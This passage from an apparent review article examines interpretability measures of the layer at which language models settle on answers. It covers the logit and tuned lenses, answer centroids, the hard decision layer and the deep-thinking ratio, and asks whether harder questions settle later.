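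The printed lens formula also omits the final normalisation. This may be shorthand, but the omission would change the readings if the researchers computed them that way. In the two-number toy model used earlier to explain the logit lens, the vector (1, 7) gives "Chicago" a probability of 86.8 percent with normalisation and over 99.99 percent without it.

Chen and colleagues score a whole text by counting the tokens that settle in the last layers of the model, starting at 0.85 times the number of layers, rounded up. In GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI with 36 layers, this includes tokens that settle at layer 31 or later. If 30 of 200 tokens do, the "deep-thinking ratio" is 15 percent. Chen and colleagues relate this ratio to the accuracy of the model's answers. Under their formula, lowering the boundary from 0.85 to 0.80 widens the band of deep layers from six to eight, and raising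 it to 0.95 narrows the band to two. Their paper mistakenly states that a lower boundary restricts the count to a narrower band.

### Slow answers and wrong answers

Suppose a 40-layer model prefers the wrong answer, "Chicago", from layer 3 onward and outputs it. The answer depth is 3 if measured against the model's own answer, as in prediction depth, but 40 if measured against the correct answer, as in time to decision. A person who quickly types "Chicago" makes an error but still has a short reaction time, so the model's own answer is the better standard for a measure meant to correspond to reaction time. Baldock and colleagues considered using the true class but chose the predicted one. Time to decision measures how late a model settles on the correct answer.

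Using the model's own answer creates a different problem in language models. After "The capital of Illinois is", the most probable next token might be "a" or "located", and the score would then measure when that word became the model's top prediction. Comparing two named cities avoids this. Hu and colleagues also chose base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, because such training can shift probability to tokens unrelated to the answer. But comparing two cities misses any third candidate. "Springfield" could be more probable than "Chicago" from layer 6 while "Peoria" is more probable than both until layer 7.

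Scoring wrong answers at the last layer makes the average time to decision depend on errors as well as slowness. Suppose a 40-layer model answers ten easy questions correctly, each with a time to decision of 20. On ten questions with a tempting wrong answer, it gets eight right, also with a time of 20, and two wrong, which score 40. The average rises to 24, although the correct answers came no later. An answer that becomes correct only at layer 40 would get the same score as one that was wrong throughout. A model that prefers the correct answer from layer 10 to 39 and then switches would presumably also score 40, though Hu and colleagues mention only models that never favour the correct answer.

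Hu and colleagues handled errors differently for the people in their capitals experiment, analysing response times only for trials with a correct answer. The equivalent for models would be to analyse the layers of correct answers separately and report accuracy alongside them.

### Answers of more than one token

Hu and colleagues compute the log-odds from the first token of each answer. A model generates each token in a separate forward pass, so an answer of several tokens has several series of log-odds and no single layer at which the model reaches the whole answer. Using the first token is a practical solution, but many answers can share that token, as "New Orleans" and "New York" share "New".

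Suppose the question is the capital of Louisiana, Baton Rouge, and the model's final output gives "New" 30 percent and "Baton" 20 percent. The first-token log-odds are −0.41, so the time to decision is the last layer. If "Orleans" follows "New" 40 percent of the time and "Rouge" follows "Baton" 99 percent of the time, the full answers have probabilities of 12 percent for New Orleans and 19.8 percent for Baton Rouge. Hu and colleagues judge accuracy by the full answers, so this item would count as correct but have the time to decision of an error.

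If both answers begin with the same token, the log-odds are zero at every layer. Zero counts as non-negative, so the time to decision would be layer 1, even if the model could not identify the right answer.

### Models with different numbers of layers

The language models that Hu and colleagues tested have between 12 and 126 layers. Layer 12 is the last layer of the smallest GPT-2 but less than a tenth of the way through Llama-3.1 405B. Dividing the answer's layer by the model's total number of layers puts both models on a scale from 0 to 1, as Baldock and colleagues did when they plotted prediction depths from different networks together. But if a 40-layer model and an 80-layer model both reach their answer at layer 20, their answer depths are 0.5 and 0.25, even though they took the same number of steps. If layers stand in for elapsed time, it isn't obvious that the larger model was twice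 as fast.

The areas grow with the number of layers as well. If the same curve is stretched over ten times as many layers, its sum is roughly ten times as large, so a comparison between models should use the average per layer. The number of layers can affect even change of mind, which isn't measured in layers. Change of mind depends on the lowest reading, and if the readings are noisy, a model with more layers has more chances to produce a very low one.

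Comparing items within a single model avoids most of these problems. When Hu and colleagues predicted human data, they rescaled their measures and fitted a separate regression for each model, so the number of layers didn't affect the fit. Correlations between models don't need a common scale either, because they depend only on whether the same items come out relatively early or late. Baldock and colleagues found that prediction depths correlated more strongly between two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and VGG16, than between VGG16 and a plain multilayer perceptron.

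## Does the answer build up gradually or appear at one layer?

The rules for answer depth assign a layer to every question, even when nothing unusual happens at that layer. A log-odds curve that rises slowly past zero at layer 20 gets the same time to decision as one that jumps past zero there. The difference matters for the comparison with reaction time, because if a model's answers all appeared suddenly at the same layer, there would be no differences between questions to measure. Studies of factual questions and multiple-choice tests have found such jumps, while studies of ordinary text more often describe a prediction that forms gradually over many layers.

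### Answer centroids

In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) asked four open models 2,256 factual questions with only 62 possible answers: 24 countries, 16 cities, 12 languages and 10 sports. "What country is Aníbal Ponce a citizen of?" therefore has the same answer, Argentina, as many other questions, including some about towns and films. At every layer, Rana recorded the residual stream at the last position of the prompt, where the model starts its reply.

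Rana read these vectors with a nearest-centroid probe. Each answer's centroid is the average vector of the questions the model gave that answer to, whether right or wrong. If a model wrongly answers "Chile" to the question about Ponce, for example, that question counts towards the centroid of Chile. Rana built the centroids from questions about half of the people, towns and other subjects, and tested them on questions about the other half.

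Readability is the share of test questions whose vector is closest to the centroid of the model's own answer, among centroids of the same kind. If the vectors contained no information about the answer, readability would be about 4 percent for countries and 10 percent for sports. A few dimensions with very large values would otherwise dominate these distances, so Rana first reduced each vector to the 128 directions with the most variation and rescaled those directions to count equally.

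| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onset layer | 15 of 32 | 20 of 28 | 26 of 42 | 10 of 16 |
| Readability one layer earlier | 32% | 28% | 35% | 35% |
| Readability at the onset layer | 71% | 67% | 83% | 74% |
| Highest readability | 94% | 92% | 92% | 86% |

The onset layer is the first layer at which readability has covered half the distance from chance to its peak. It falls between 47 and 71 percent of the way through the network. A smooth curve would also have an onset layer under this rule, so the evidence for a jump is how much readability rises in a single layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, it rises by 39 percentage points in one layer, while an even rise from chance to the peak would add fewer than 3 points per layer.

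Rana used two controls. Pairing each question with the answer to another fact chosen at random lowered readability to 6 to 8 percent. Replacing the model's vectors with ones based only on the question's spelling gave 11 to 18 percent, because spelling can hint at the answer, as when a name looks Japanese. The models' readability before the jump was higher than in both controls, at 20 to 55 percent, but it didn't grow as the jump approached. Rana suggests that this early signal may come from what a model associates with a name before it retrieves the fact.

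In Llama-3.1-8B, centroids built from one kind of question, such as citizenship, also identified the answers to other kinds, such as a film's country, 91 percent of the time near the end of the network. Removing the directions that the unembedding uses for the answer names did not change how readable the answers were there, so the centroids contain more than a word's output direction.

The jump was much smaller for sports (7 to 19 points) than for the other kinds of answer (41 to 52). Sports are the only answers in the set that aren't names. But there are only ten of them, all from one kind of question, so Rana can't tell which of these differences explains the smaller jump.

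A nearest-centroid rule can also make a smooth movement look abrupt. If most questions were just short of halfway to their centroid at layer 14 and just past halfway at layer 15, readability would jump even though the vectors had barely moved. Rana's second measure, tightness, is less prone to this problem. It divides the squared distances between centroids by the squared distances of questions from their own centroid, without rescaling the vectors. Tightness rose 16- to 25-fold from its lowest to its highest point. On a logarithmic scale, 16 to 32 percent of that rise came in the steps into and out of the onset layer, compared with 5 to 13 percent if the rise had been even. Tightness then kept rising for about ten layers, so by this measure the change is concentrated around the onset but far from complete there.

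### Moving a vector to another answer

Rana also tested whether the models use the centroids. For questions that a model had answered wrongly, Rana took the vector h at one layer and added the difference between the centroids of the right answer and the given one:

h′ = h + c(right) − c(given)

Suppose Chile's centroid is (4, 0), Argentina's is (0, 4), and a question that the model answers with "Chile" has the vector (3, 1). Subtracting Chile's centroid and adding Argentina's gives the new vector, (−1, 5). The new vector differs from Argentina's centroid by (−1, 1), just as the old one differed from Chile's, so whatever else was particular to the question is preserved.

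Before the onset, these moves corrected 0 to 1 percent of wrong answers. At 90 percent depth, they corrected 83 percent in Llama-3.2-1B and 94 to 97 percent in the other three models. Random moves of the same length changed the reply in 14 to 34 percent of cases but produced the right answer in only 2 to 4 percent. Moves towards a randomly chosen third answer produced that answer in 82 to 95 percent of cases.

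The high success rates late in the network are weaker evidence than they look. By then, the moves are 42 to 49 percent as long as the vector, and few layers remain. Rana acknowledges that such a move could write the answer directly into the vector, and would then work whether or not the model normally relied on the centroids.

Comparing moves of similar size before and after the onset is more informative, and it shows smaller effects. At the last depth Rana tested before the onset, moves of 5 to 8 percent of the vector's length corrected 0 to 1 percent of wrong answers. At the first depth tested at or after the onset, moves of 6 to 8 percent corrected 4 to 16 percent. Rana also tried larger moves in Llama-3.2-1B, where a move of 17 percent corrected 36 percent of wrong answers at the onset layer but at most 2 percent before it. Before the onset, even a move of 44 percent did no better than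 a random one.

One possible reason, which Rana has not tested, is that attention brings the answer to the last position only at the onset layer, and that it then overwrites anything added there before. If so, the model might have found "Argentina" several layers earlier, at the position of Ponce's name. The onset layer would then be where the answer is transferred, and the time spent finding it could still differ between questions.

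### The hard decision layer

*The Hard Decision Layer* reports a similar jump in multiple-choice tests. Its experiments used four models and 100 four-option questions from each of four test sets. At each layer, the logit lens ranks the letters A to D against one another. The hard decision layer is the one where the average rank of the model's final choice drops the most. (The printed formula reverses the subtraction and would pick the largest rise, but the reported results are drops.) The average rank would be 2.5 if the ordering were random, and 1 if the final choice ranked first on every question.

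| Model | Layer on three test sets | Layer on SuperGPQA | Average rank on MMLU-Pro, one layer before and at the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 25 | 2.52, 1.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 23 | 2.72, 1.97 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 33 | 2.54, 1.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 20 | 2.09, 1.35 |

Accuracy before the jump was mostly near the 25 percent expected from guessing, though Mistral was already at 45 percent on CommonsenseQA. The largest jump was Qwen's on the same test set, from 26 to 87 percent. The paper describes these accuracies in one place as averages over all layers before and after the jump, and in another as values from two neighbouring layers. If they are averages, a rise in only the last two or three layers before the jump would barely change them. The average ranks are better evidence of a sudden change because they do come from neighbouring layers.

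The paper calls the layer fixed, and it is in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and test set. Both exceptions are on SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test on which every model had its lowest final accuracy. They are weak evidence that harder questions push the decision to later layers. Granite's layer moved by only one, and Qwen's and Mistral's didn't move. Llama's moved by five, but it returned to 18 when the researchers fine-tuned the model on similar questions. Also, if two layers have drops of nearly the same size, a few of the 100 questions can determine which is larger.

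A more basic problem with using the hard decision layer as evidence about reaction time is that the rule works on averages over questions, so it can't show how much individual questions differ. If 40 of 100 questions settled at layer 18 and the other 60 were spread over layers 19 to 32, the largest drop would still be at layer 18.

The average ranks do limit how many questions could have had their final letter in first place at a given layer. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen's average of 1.09 at layer 25 means that the ranks of 100 questions add up to 109. Each question whose final letter isn't yet in first place adds at least one extra rank, so at least 91 questions already had theirs in first place, and Qwen comes close to having one layer for all questions. Llama's average of 1.97 at layer 18 leaves 97 extra ranks. One question can add at most three, so at least 33 questions did not yet have their final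 letter in first place, which is too many for that layer to fit all questions.

Rana's results are also consistent with answers becoming readable at different layers for different questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the answer was readable for 71 percent of questions at the onset layer and 94 percent at the peak, so at least 23 percent of questions became readable only after the onset layer. In Gemma-2-9B, at least 9 percent did.

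Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, used the tuned lens to find the prediction depth of each multiple-choice question for five models and 11 datasets. On average, the probability of the chosen letter rose abruptly. The depths of right and wrong answers peaked at similar layers, but wrong answers tended to settle later in 81 of 85 combinations of model and dataset (counting variants of some datasets separately). Only 27 of the correlations were above 0.3.

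### Early guesses and later corrections

Research on ordinary text suggests a more gradual process. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), Gupta, Yeung and colleagues ran four models on Wikipedia passages and used the tuned lens to read the top prediction at each layer. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 percent of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, such as "the", compared with only about a third at the last layer. About 80 percent of those early predictions changed by the last layer. They call this pattern "guess-then-refine". Early layers have little context, so common words are the best guess, and later layers replace them with words that fit.

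An answer can appear suddenly at one layer even if earlier layers predict other tokens. If the top prediction after "The capital of Illinois is" is "the" at layer 3, that isn't a partial version of "Springfield", and "Springfield" could still abruptly become the top prediction at layer 20. Averaging can also hide jumps. If each of a thousand tokens settled abruptly, but at different layers, the share of settled tokens would rise smoothly.

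The early guesses may also come partly from the lens. With the logit lens, Gupta and colleagues saw mostly rare tokens in the early layers, which they attribute to that lens failing to decode those layers. To check the tuned lens, they trained a version in which "the" had a thousandth of its usual weight. "The" was still one of the most frequent early predictions, so its weight in training is a less likely explanation. But a lens with little information to decode may still produce a near-constant guess, as the tuned lens did in the early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. That guess would be the best prediction anyone could make from the layer, but the model itself may not have made it.

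The settling layer also varies much more in ordinary text than the hard decision layer would suggest. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B, determiners such as "the" first became the top prediction around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. Some of this is luck, because a model that starts by predicting common words will sometimes be right. But Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern when they recorded the last time a token became the top prediction, which excludes early predictions that the model drops and later returns to.

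Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, studied what happens after the top prediction has settled. They applied the logit lens to the 48-layer GPT2-XL and found the layer from which each place in the final ranking kept the same token. On average, first place settled before second, second before third, and so on. They measured the strength of this pattern with a strict version of Kendall's tau:

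τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs of places that settled in the expected order, and D is the number that settled in the opposite order or at the same layer. The average was 0.187, meaning about 59 percent of pairs were in order. In an untrained copy with random weights, it was 0.082, or about 54 percent, so part of the ordering exists before training. This may be because the gap between first and second place is often larger than the gap between fourth and fifth, so small changes in the late layers reshuffle the lower places more easily.

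Lioubashevski and colleagues propose that the model works on one place in the ranking at a time and that a discrete switch marks each place as finished. On this view, the ranking does not form gradually, even though it settles place by place. In one of their examples, the model predicts "artist" after both "wanted" and "the" in the same text, but settles on it at layer 25 in one case and layer 40 in the other. When they copied the vector from layer 25 of the early case into layer 26 of the late one, "artist" settled there immediately. Vectors from before the settling layer almost never had this effect.

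This test can't show whether the copied vector carried a switch or just the answer. The vector already had "artist" as its top prediction, so copying it should make the model settle on "artist" early even without a switch. A vector from just before the settling layer had a different top prediction, which explains why copying that one failed. The example is more useful as evidence that a model can settle on the same word 15 layers earlier in one context than in another. It doesn't show how common such differences are, because the researchers chose pairs at least ten layers apart.

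How sharply the answer appears depends on the model, even when the method is the same. With the logit lens, *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) traced the probability of known next words through three small models (surprisal is the negative log probability of a word). The probability changed sharply at the last layer in GPT-2 and RoBERTa but rose gradually in Pythia-160M. A sharp change at the last layer is hard to interpret, since it may only mean that the lens can't decode the earlier layers.

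### Choosing an option and finding its letter

Multiple-choice questions add a step, because a model that picks "Springfield" then has to output its letter, such as "C". In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) separated these steps in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. They trained probes to identify the winning option at the line break after the last option and at the words that introduce the answer. They then reassigned the letters at random, kept the options in the same order and tested the probes without retraining them.

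At the line break, the probes could still identify the position of the winning option in the middle layers, but not its new letter. Where the answer was due, they could identify the new letter in the late layers, but no longer the position. This suggests that the model first picks an option by its content and then looks up the letter. But the evidence for the first step is weaker. Wong and colleagues swapped the part of the vector that the probe reads, and the output changed only when they did this at the last token before the answer. The swap had almost no effect at the line break, so the information there may not control the output in the form that the probe reads.

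Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, looked for the layer that determines which letter a model gives as its answer to a multiple-choice question. They gave Olmo 7B Instruct, a 32-layer model, the same question with the options in two orders, so that the right letter was A in one run and B in the other. They copied the vector at the last position from one run to the other, one layer at a time. Copying it at layer 24 switched the letter, both on a task of copying a colour and on HellaSwag, a harder test of choosing how a passage continues. The logit lens showed the largest increases for the letter at layers 26 and 29, a little after the vector already contained the choice. When the options had unusual labels such as Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and one small Qwen model sometimes favoured A to D at first and switched to the right labels only in later layers.

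Gupta and colleagues found a related division in Pythia-6.9B. The letters A to D reached the top ranks in the first half of the model, and the choice between them came later. To test this, they took the vector at the answer position of a question about sentiment, whose possible answers were "positive" and "negative", and copied it into a run on a lettered question. The model still answered with a letter when they copied the vector at an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it at a later one.

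The hard decision layer may therefore be where the model looks up a letter, roughly as a person finds the right button after deciding on an answer. Looking up a letter is much the same task for a question about chemistry as for one about everyday life, which would explain why the layer rarely moves between test sets. It would also explain a result with Roman numerals. With the labels A to D, the jump took Qwen3-4B to 70 percent accuracy, close to its final 72 percent. With i to iv, the jump was at the same layer but took accuracy only to 57 percent, and the remaining layers raised it to 77 percent.

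Looking up option letters can't explain every jump, because Rana's questions had no options. Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B. Its onset was at layer 15 for open questions, and its hard decision layer was 18 for most multiple-choice sets. That order fits the idea that finding the letter takes extra layers. But one figure comes from centroids and the other from the logit lens, which tends to detect answers late, so the difference in methods could also explain the three-layer gap.

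### A shared layer as a clock

If a model settled all 100 questions at layer 25, the layer's correlation with human response times would be undefined, because the layer would not vary. The layer could still distinguish models, since Rana's onset differs between them, but researchers who use reaction times to study difficulty need differences between items.

Prediction depth would vary somewhat even if a model reached its answer at the same layer on every question. Suppose the four letters are in random order at every layer before 25, and the final letter leads on every question from layer 25 onward. The final letter would already lead at layer 24 by chance on a quarter of the questions. Prediction depth would then be 25 for 75 percent of questions, 24 for about 19 percent and lower for the other 6 percent, and none of these differences would reflect difficulty. A bias toward one letter could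 make the differences look systematic. Gupta and colleagues saw some preference for option A in the middle layers of Pythia-6.9B, which would make questions with the answer A appear to settle early.

Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice questions is close to this case, so its answer depth would be a poor candidate for predicting human response times. Depth has more room to vary in Llama-3.1-8B, where at least a third of MMLU-Pro questions are unsettled at the hard decision layer, and more still in GPT2-XL on ordinary text. Researchers who want to correlate depth with response time would first have to show that depths in their model vary more than chance and letter bias would produce.

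Questions can also settle at the same layer but differ in how the candidate answers rank there. Rana took open questions that the model answered wrongly and split them by whether it picked the right answer when offered four options. At the onset layer, the right answer's centroid typically ranked first or second by closeness when it did, and fourth to eighth when it didn't. A measure based on the strength of competing answers could detect this difference, but it would not be a count of layers.

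## Do harder questions settle at later layers?

Within a single test, items that settle at later layers tend to be those a network learned late in training or gets wrong. However, a language model's predictions don't consistently settle later on harder tests. Long written solutions show the reverse pattern, since they are more often right when more of their tokens settle late.

### Images that settle late

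Baldock and colleagues compared the prediction depths of image classifiers across four sets of small images. In ResNet18, the average depth was lowest for pictures of clothing, then house numbers, then objects and animals sorted into 10 classes, then objects and animals sorted into 100 classes. Most people would probably rank the difficulty of these tasks in the same order. But predictions for the 100-class set may settle late partly because the k-nearest-neighbour probes have fewer stored examples of each class.

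Comparing images within one set avoids this problem. Baldock and colleagues trained 250 copies of a network, each time leaving out a different random tenth of the images, and recorded the prediction depth of the omitted images. Predictions that settled in early layers were more often correct and varied less between networks. The depth of an image in one ResNet18 predicted how strongly 24 other copies agreed on its class.

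In another experiment, the researchers made some images hard on purpose by giving 40 percent of one training set random labels, then trained VGG16 on the result. Probes in the early layers tended to put a mislabelled image in its original class, and only those in later layers gave it the random label. The mislabelled images were picked at random, so nothing about the pictures themselves can explain this.

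Networks settle early on some hard images, though. When Baldock and colleagues left pictures of birds flying against a blue sky out of the training data, the network quickly settled on "airplane" for them. Its predictions for images of this kind were nearly always wrong. An early answer is therefore clear to the network but may be wrong.

For other images, the extra layers made predictions worse. The researchers picked 100 images whose predictions settled late when the images were left out of training, but early when the network had trained on them with their labels. The full network classified only 25 percent of them correctly, while a probe at layer 4 classified 98 percent correctly. Finding these images requires their labels, so this method can't correct predictions for new pictures. But it shows that a prediction can settle late because later layers replace a right answer.

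Prediction depth also contains some of the same information as the final output. Across 25 copies of VGG16, an image's average depth had a correlation of −0.70 with its output margin, the gap between the two highest logits, so images that settled late often had uncertain final predictions. Average depth had a correlation of −0.69 with the input margin, an estimate of the smallest change to the image that would change the predicted class.

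Baldock and colleagues then trained a network with an objective that doesn't reward large output margins. Its average margin was 0.0002, compared with 16 for a normally trained network, and its classes became separable only in the last layers. This is consistent with a link between low confidence and late settling. But the researchers also changed the optimiser and learning rate, so the small margin may not have caused the delay.

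### Questions that a language model learns late

Belrose and colleagues tested whether prediction depth tracks difficulty in a language model, Pythia 12B. They measured the difficulty of each multiple-choice question by its "iteration learned", the training step after which the model's choice no longer changed. They found this step using 143 copies of the model saved at regular intervals during training. They used the tuned lens to find each question's prediction depth in the finished model, and correlated the two measures across the questions in each test. They repeated this with the logit lens.

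The table shows 5 of the 11 tests with reported results. The correlations are rank correlations, which depend only on how the questions rank on each measure.

| Test | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PiQA (physical common sense) | 0.660 | 0.620 | 76.1% |
| SST-2 (positive or negative reviews) | 0.555 | 0.292 | 64.7% |
| LogiQA (logic exam questions) | 0.498 | 0.277 | 21.4% |
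| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 0.409 | −0.099 | 53.0% |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.156 | 0.347 | 60.0% |

With the tuned lens, the correlation was positive on all 11 tests and averaged 0.49. With the logit lens, it averaged 0.32 and was negative on two tests. The results differed most on a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, where the correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens. On that test, late-learned questions appear to settle later with the tuned lens but earlier with the logit lens.

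The name "iteration learned" is a little misleading, because the model's choice can stop changing without being right. LogiQA has four options per question, so the model's accuracy of 21.4 percent is no better than guessing, yet the correlation is 0.498. The model can't have needed more layers to work out the harder logic questions, because it couldn't do the test.

Near-ties between options could explain the correlation without any extra processing. Suppose the finished model gives option A 51 percent and option B 49 percent. A small change in the weights during training, or a small change from one layer to the next, could easily have reversed their order. If A has 95 percent instead, such changes will usually leave it ahead. Questions with near-ties would therefore look as if they were learned late in training and settled at later layers. The correlation of −0.70 between depth and output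 margin in image classifiers is consistent with this explanation, as is the tendency of wrong answers to settle later in the multiple-choice study by Kim, Yoo and Oh.

### More steps and harder mathematics

Some questions take several steps to answer. To name the capital of the country where the author of *Dracula* was born, a model might first find Bram Stoker, then Ireland, then Dublin. If the model works through these steps in order within one forward pass, a question with more steps should need more layers.

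In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) looked for this in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They skipped one layer at a time for the earlier part of a text and measured how much this changed the work of later layers on the tokens that followed. They call this effect the importance of the layer, e(ℓ), and combined the importances into a depth score:

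d = ( 1·e(1) + 2·e(2) + … + L·e(L) ) / ( e(1) + e(2) + … + e(L) )

This score is the average layer number, weighted by each layer's importance. If the layers of a three-layer model have importances of 3, 2 and 1, the score is 10/6, or 1.67. If the importances are 1, 2 and 3, it is 14/6, or 2.33.

The researchers computed the score on 20 problems from each difficulty level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and on 20 questions for each number of steps in MQuAKE, a set of questions like the one about *Dracula*. The score did not rise with difficulty level or with the number of steps. They found the same in Llama 3.1 8B and several Qwen 3 models.

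They also traced how long the model used each part of a short arithmetic problem. At a given layer, they replaced one token's vector with an average vector containing no information about the problem, and checked whether the answer changed. All the tokens mattered until about the middle of the model and had little effect after that. If the model calculated in steps, the numbers for the last step should have mattered until later layers than the numbers for the first. The results were less clear for a two-step factual question.

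The depth score is based on only 20 problems per level, and it measures how a layer affects later tokens, not when the current prediction settles. Suppose the last number settles at layer 75 in a hard solution and at layer 50 in an easy one. If the layers in between affect only the number being written, both solutions will get about the same score. The model can also spread a hard problem over many tokens by writing out the steps, which, as Csordás and colleagues point out, moves the combining of intermediate results from the layers into the text.

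When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic, all of them used more layers for later steps, although this finding is based on inspecting four examples by hand. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic had a much smaller effect, mostly on the last one or two tokens before the answer. The flat scores of the large models may therefore come from how they were trained rather than from a limit of the architecture.

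### Three tests of increasing difficulty

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, compared three tests of differing difficulty, instead of difficulty levels within one test. The easiest was HellaSwag, in which models complete everyday passages. The other two were GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and AIME24, a high-school mathematics contest. The researchers ran 12 models based on Qwen2.5, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

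Effective depth is the part of the stack in which layers still build new results, as opposed to refining a prediction. Hu, Zhou and Zhang estimated where it ends with three rules:

- **Divergence:** the layer where the KL divergence between the logit lens's reading and the final output falls below half its maximum.
- **Overlap:** the first layer where the top five tokens under the logit lens overlap with the final top five by more than 0.3.
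- **Direction:** the layer where the outputs that layers add stop pointing against the residual stream, on average, and start pointing along it.

Here are the results for the largest base model and for a version trained to write long chains of reasoning. Both have 64 layers, apparently numbered from 0.

| Rule | Model | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | Base | 60 | 57 | 59 |
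| Divergence | Reasoning | 58 | 55 | 57 |
| Overlap | Base | 61 | 59 | 60 |
| Overlap | Reasoning | 61 | 58 | 58 |
| Direction | Base | 43 | 46 | 46 |
| Direction | Reasoning | 42 | 42 | 46 |

By the two lens rules, the contest problems reached this point slightly earlier than the everyday passages. The reasoning model did not reach it at a later layer than its base model on any test. Across the four model sizes, the two lens rules placed this point in reasoning models within two layers of where it was in their base models, with one exception. Hu, Zhou and Zhang conclude that reasoning models do better because they use longer texts, not because they compute more deeply at each token.

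The settling layer does vary somewhat between benchmarks. In the 1.5-billion-parameter base model, which has 28 layers, the divergence rule gives layer 20 for HellaSwag, 22 for GSM8K and 23 for AIME24. By the direction rule, AIME24 settled at the same layer as HellaSwag or later in all 12 models, and three or four layers later in six of them. But GSM8K, which is far easier than AIME24, settled at least as late as AIME24 in nine of the 12. This looks more like a difference between mathematics and everyday prose than an effect of difficulty.

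The exception is a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, for which the divergence rule gives layer 1 on GSM8K. The same rule gives layers 20 and 24 for that model on the other two tests, and the overlap rule gives layer 23 on GSM8K. A spike in divergence at layer 0 could explain the low value. If the divergence fell from 30 at layer 0 to 14 at layer 1, the rule would give layer 1 because 14 is less than half the maximum, even if the divergence then stayed at 14 for another 20 layers. Hu, Zhou and Zhang acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable, especially the two based on the lens.

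The lens rules would also miss many real differences. They put the end of effective depth at layer 55 or later in the 32-billion-parameter models, which leaves little room for a harder test to produce a later layer. Averaging over tokens hides differences too. If 20 tokens in a 1,000-token solution settle ten layers later than they would in an easier problem, the average rises by only 0.2 layers.

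Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Norm*, report an apparent effect of difficulty. They measured the norm, or length, of the residual-stream vectors, which rises steeply in the last quarter of the layers. In Qwen3-8B, the total late-layer norm per text was much higher on contest mathematics and graduate-level science than on MMLU-Pro, a broader and easier test. This total presumably grows with the number of tokens, and harder problems tend to lead to longer answers, so the result doesn't show that any single token required more processing in the late layers. Zhang and colleagues also found that the norm varies with both the subject and the difficulty of a test.

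### The deep-thinking ratio

The deep-thinking ratio of Chen and colleagues is the share of a solution's tokens that settle in roughly the last 15 percent of the layers. In one solution they plotted, words such as "and" and "is" often settled early, while numbers after "+" or "=" settled late. The answer, 13, settled earlier when the model repeated it. This pattern is consistent with harder-to-predict tokens settling later, but it is a single example.

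Their main result is about whole solutions. They used eight model variants: GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion parameters, each at low, medium and high reasoning levels, plus one DeepSeek and one Qwen3 reasoning model. Each variant wrote 25 solutions to every question in four tests: the mathematics contests AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For each variant and test, Chen and colleagues sorted the solutions by deep-thinking ratio, divided them into five equal bins and correlated the ratio with average accuracy across the bins. They did the same with other measures:

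| Measure | Average correlation with accuracy | Positive correlations out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep-thinking ratio | 0.687 | 30 |
| Self-certainty (how far the final predictions are from uniform) | 0.605 | 29 |
| Shortness (the number of tokens with a minus sign) | 0.594 | 29 |
| Low entropy | 0.571 | 28 |
| Log probability of the written tokens | 0.527 | 27 |

If the ratio measures effort, solutions with more effort per token are more often right. Chen and colleagues interpret the ratio this way, and contrast its correlation of 0.687 with the average of −0.594 for token count. The two exceptions are both on AIME 2024, where the correlation is −0.657 for Qwen3 and −0.192 for the smaller GPT-OSS at medium level.

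The deep-thinking ratio is less distinctive than its contrast with token count suggests. Preferring short solutions would give a correlation of 0.594. The ratio's lead of 0.093 comes from GPT-OSS-120B at its low reasoning level, where longer solutions were better on three of the four tests. On the other 29 combinations of model and test, shortness averages 0.73 and the ratio 0.68. Chen and colleagues object that preferring short solutions only works after one has seen that they are better. The ratio's correlation was positive even in the three cases where longer solutions were better.

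A ratio can also be high because a solution is short. Chen and colleagues print two attempts at the same geometry problem. The wrong one has 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9 percent, which makes about 3,850 late-settling tokens. The right one has 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0 percent, which makes about 710. If each late-settling token is a unit of effort, the wrong solution took more than five times as much effort as the right one.

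A similar problem arises across the reasoning levels of GPT-OSS-120B. Within one level, a higher deep-thinking ratio goes with better answers, but at higher levels the model writes longer solutions and gets more of them right while its ratio falls. Chen and colleagues suggest that at these levels the model does more of its work by writing extra tokens and less of it in the layers, and they caution that the ratio may not be comparable between models or settings.

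### What a correlation over five bins can show

A correlation across five bin averages can be high even when the ratio is almost useless for telling whether a single solution is right. If accuracy rose in even steps from 80.0 to 80.4 percent across evenly spaced bins, the correlation would be 1. With only five points, large correlations can also easily arise by chance. At the usual 5 percent significance level, a correlation over five points has to exceed about 0.88, and 12 of the 32 do. That threshold is only a rough guide here, because Chen and colleagues averaged their statistics over 30 random seeds, which should make them steadier than those from a single set of five points.

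Chen and colleagues do not say whether they binned the solutions to each question separately or binned the solutions to all questions together. If they binned them together, the correlation could reflect differences between questions.

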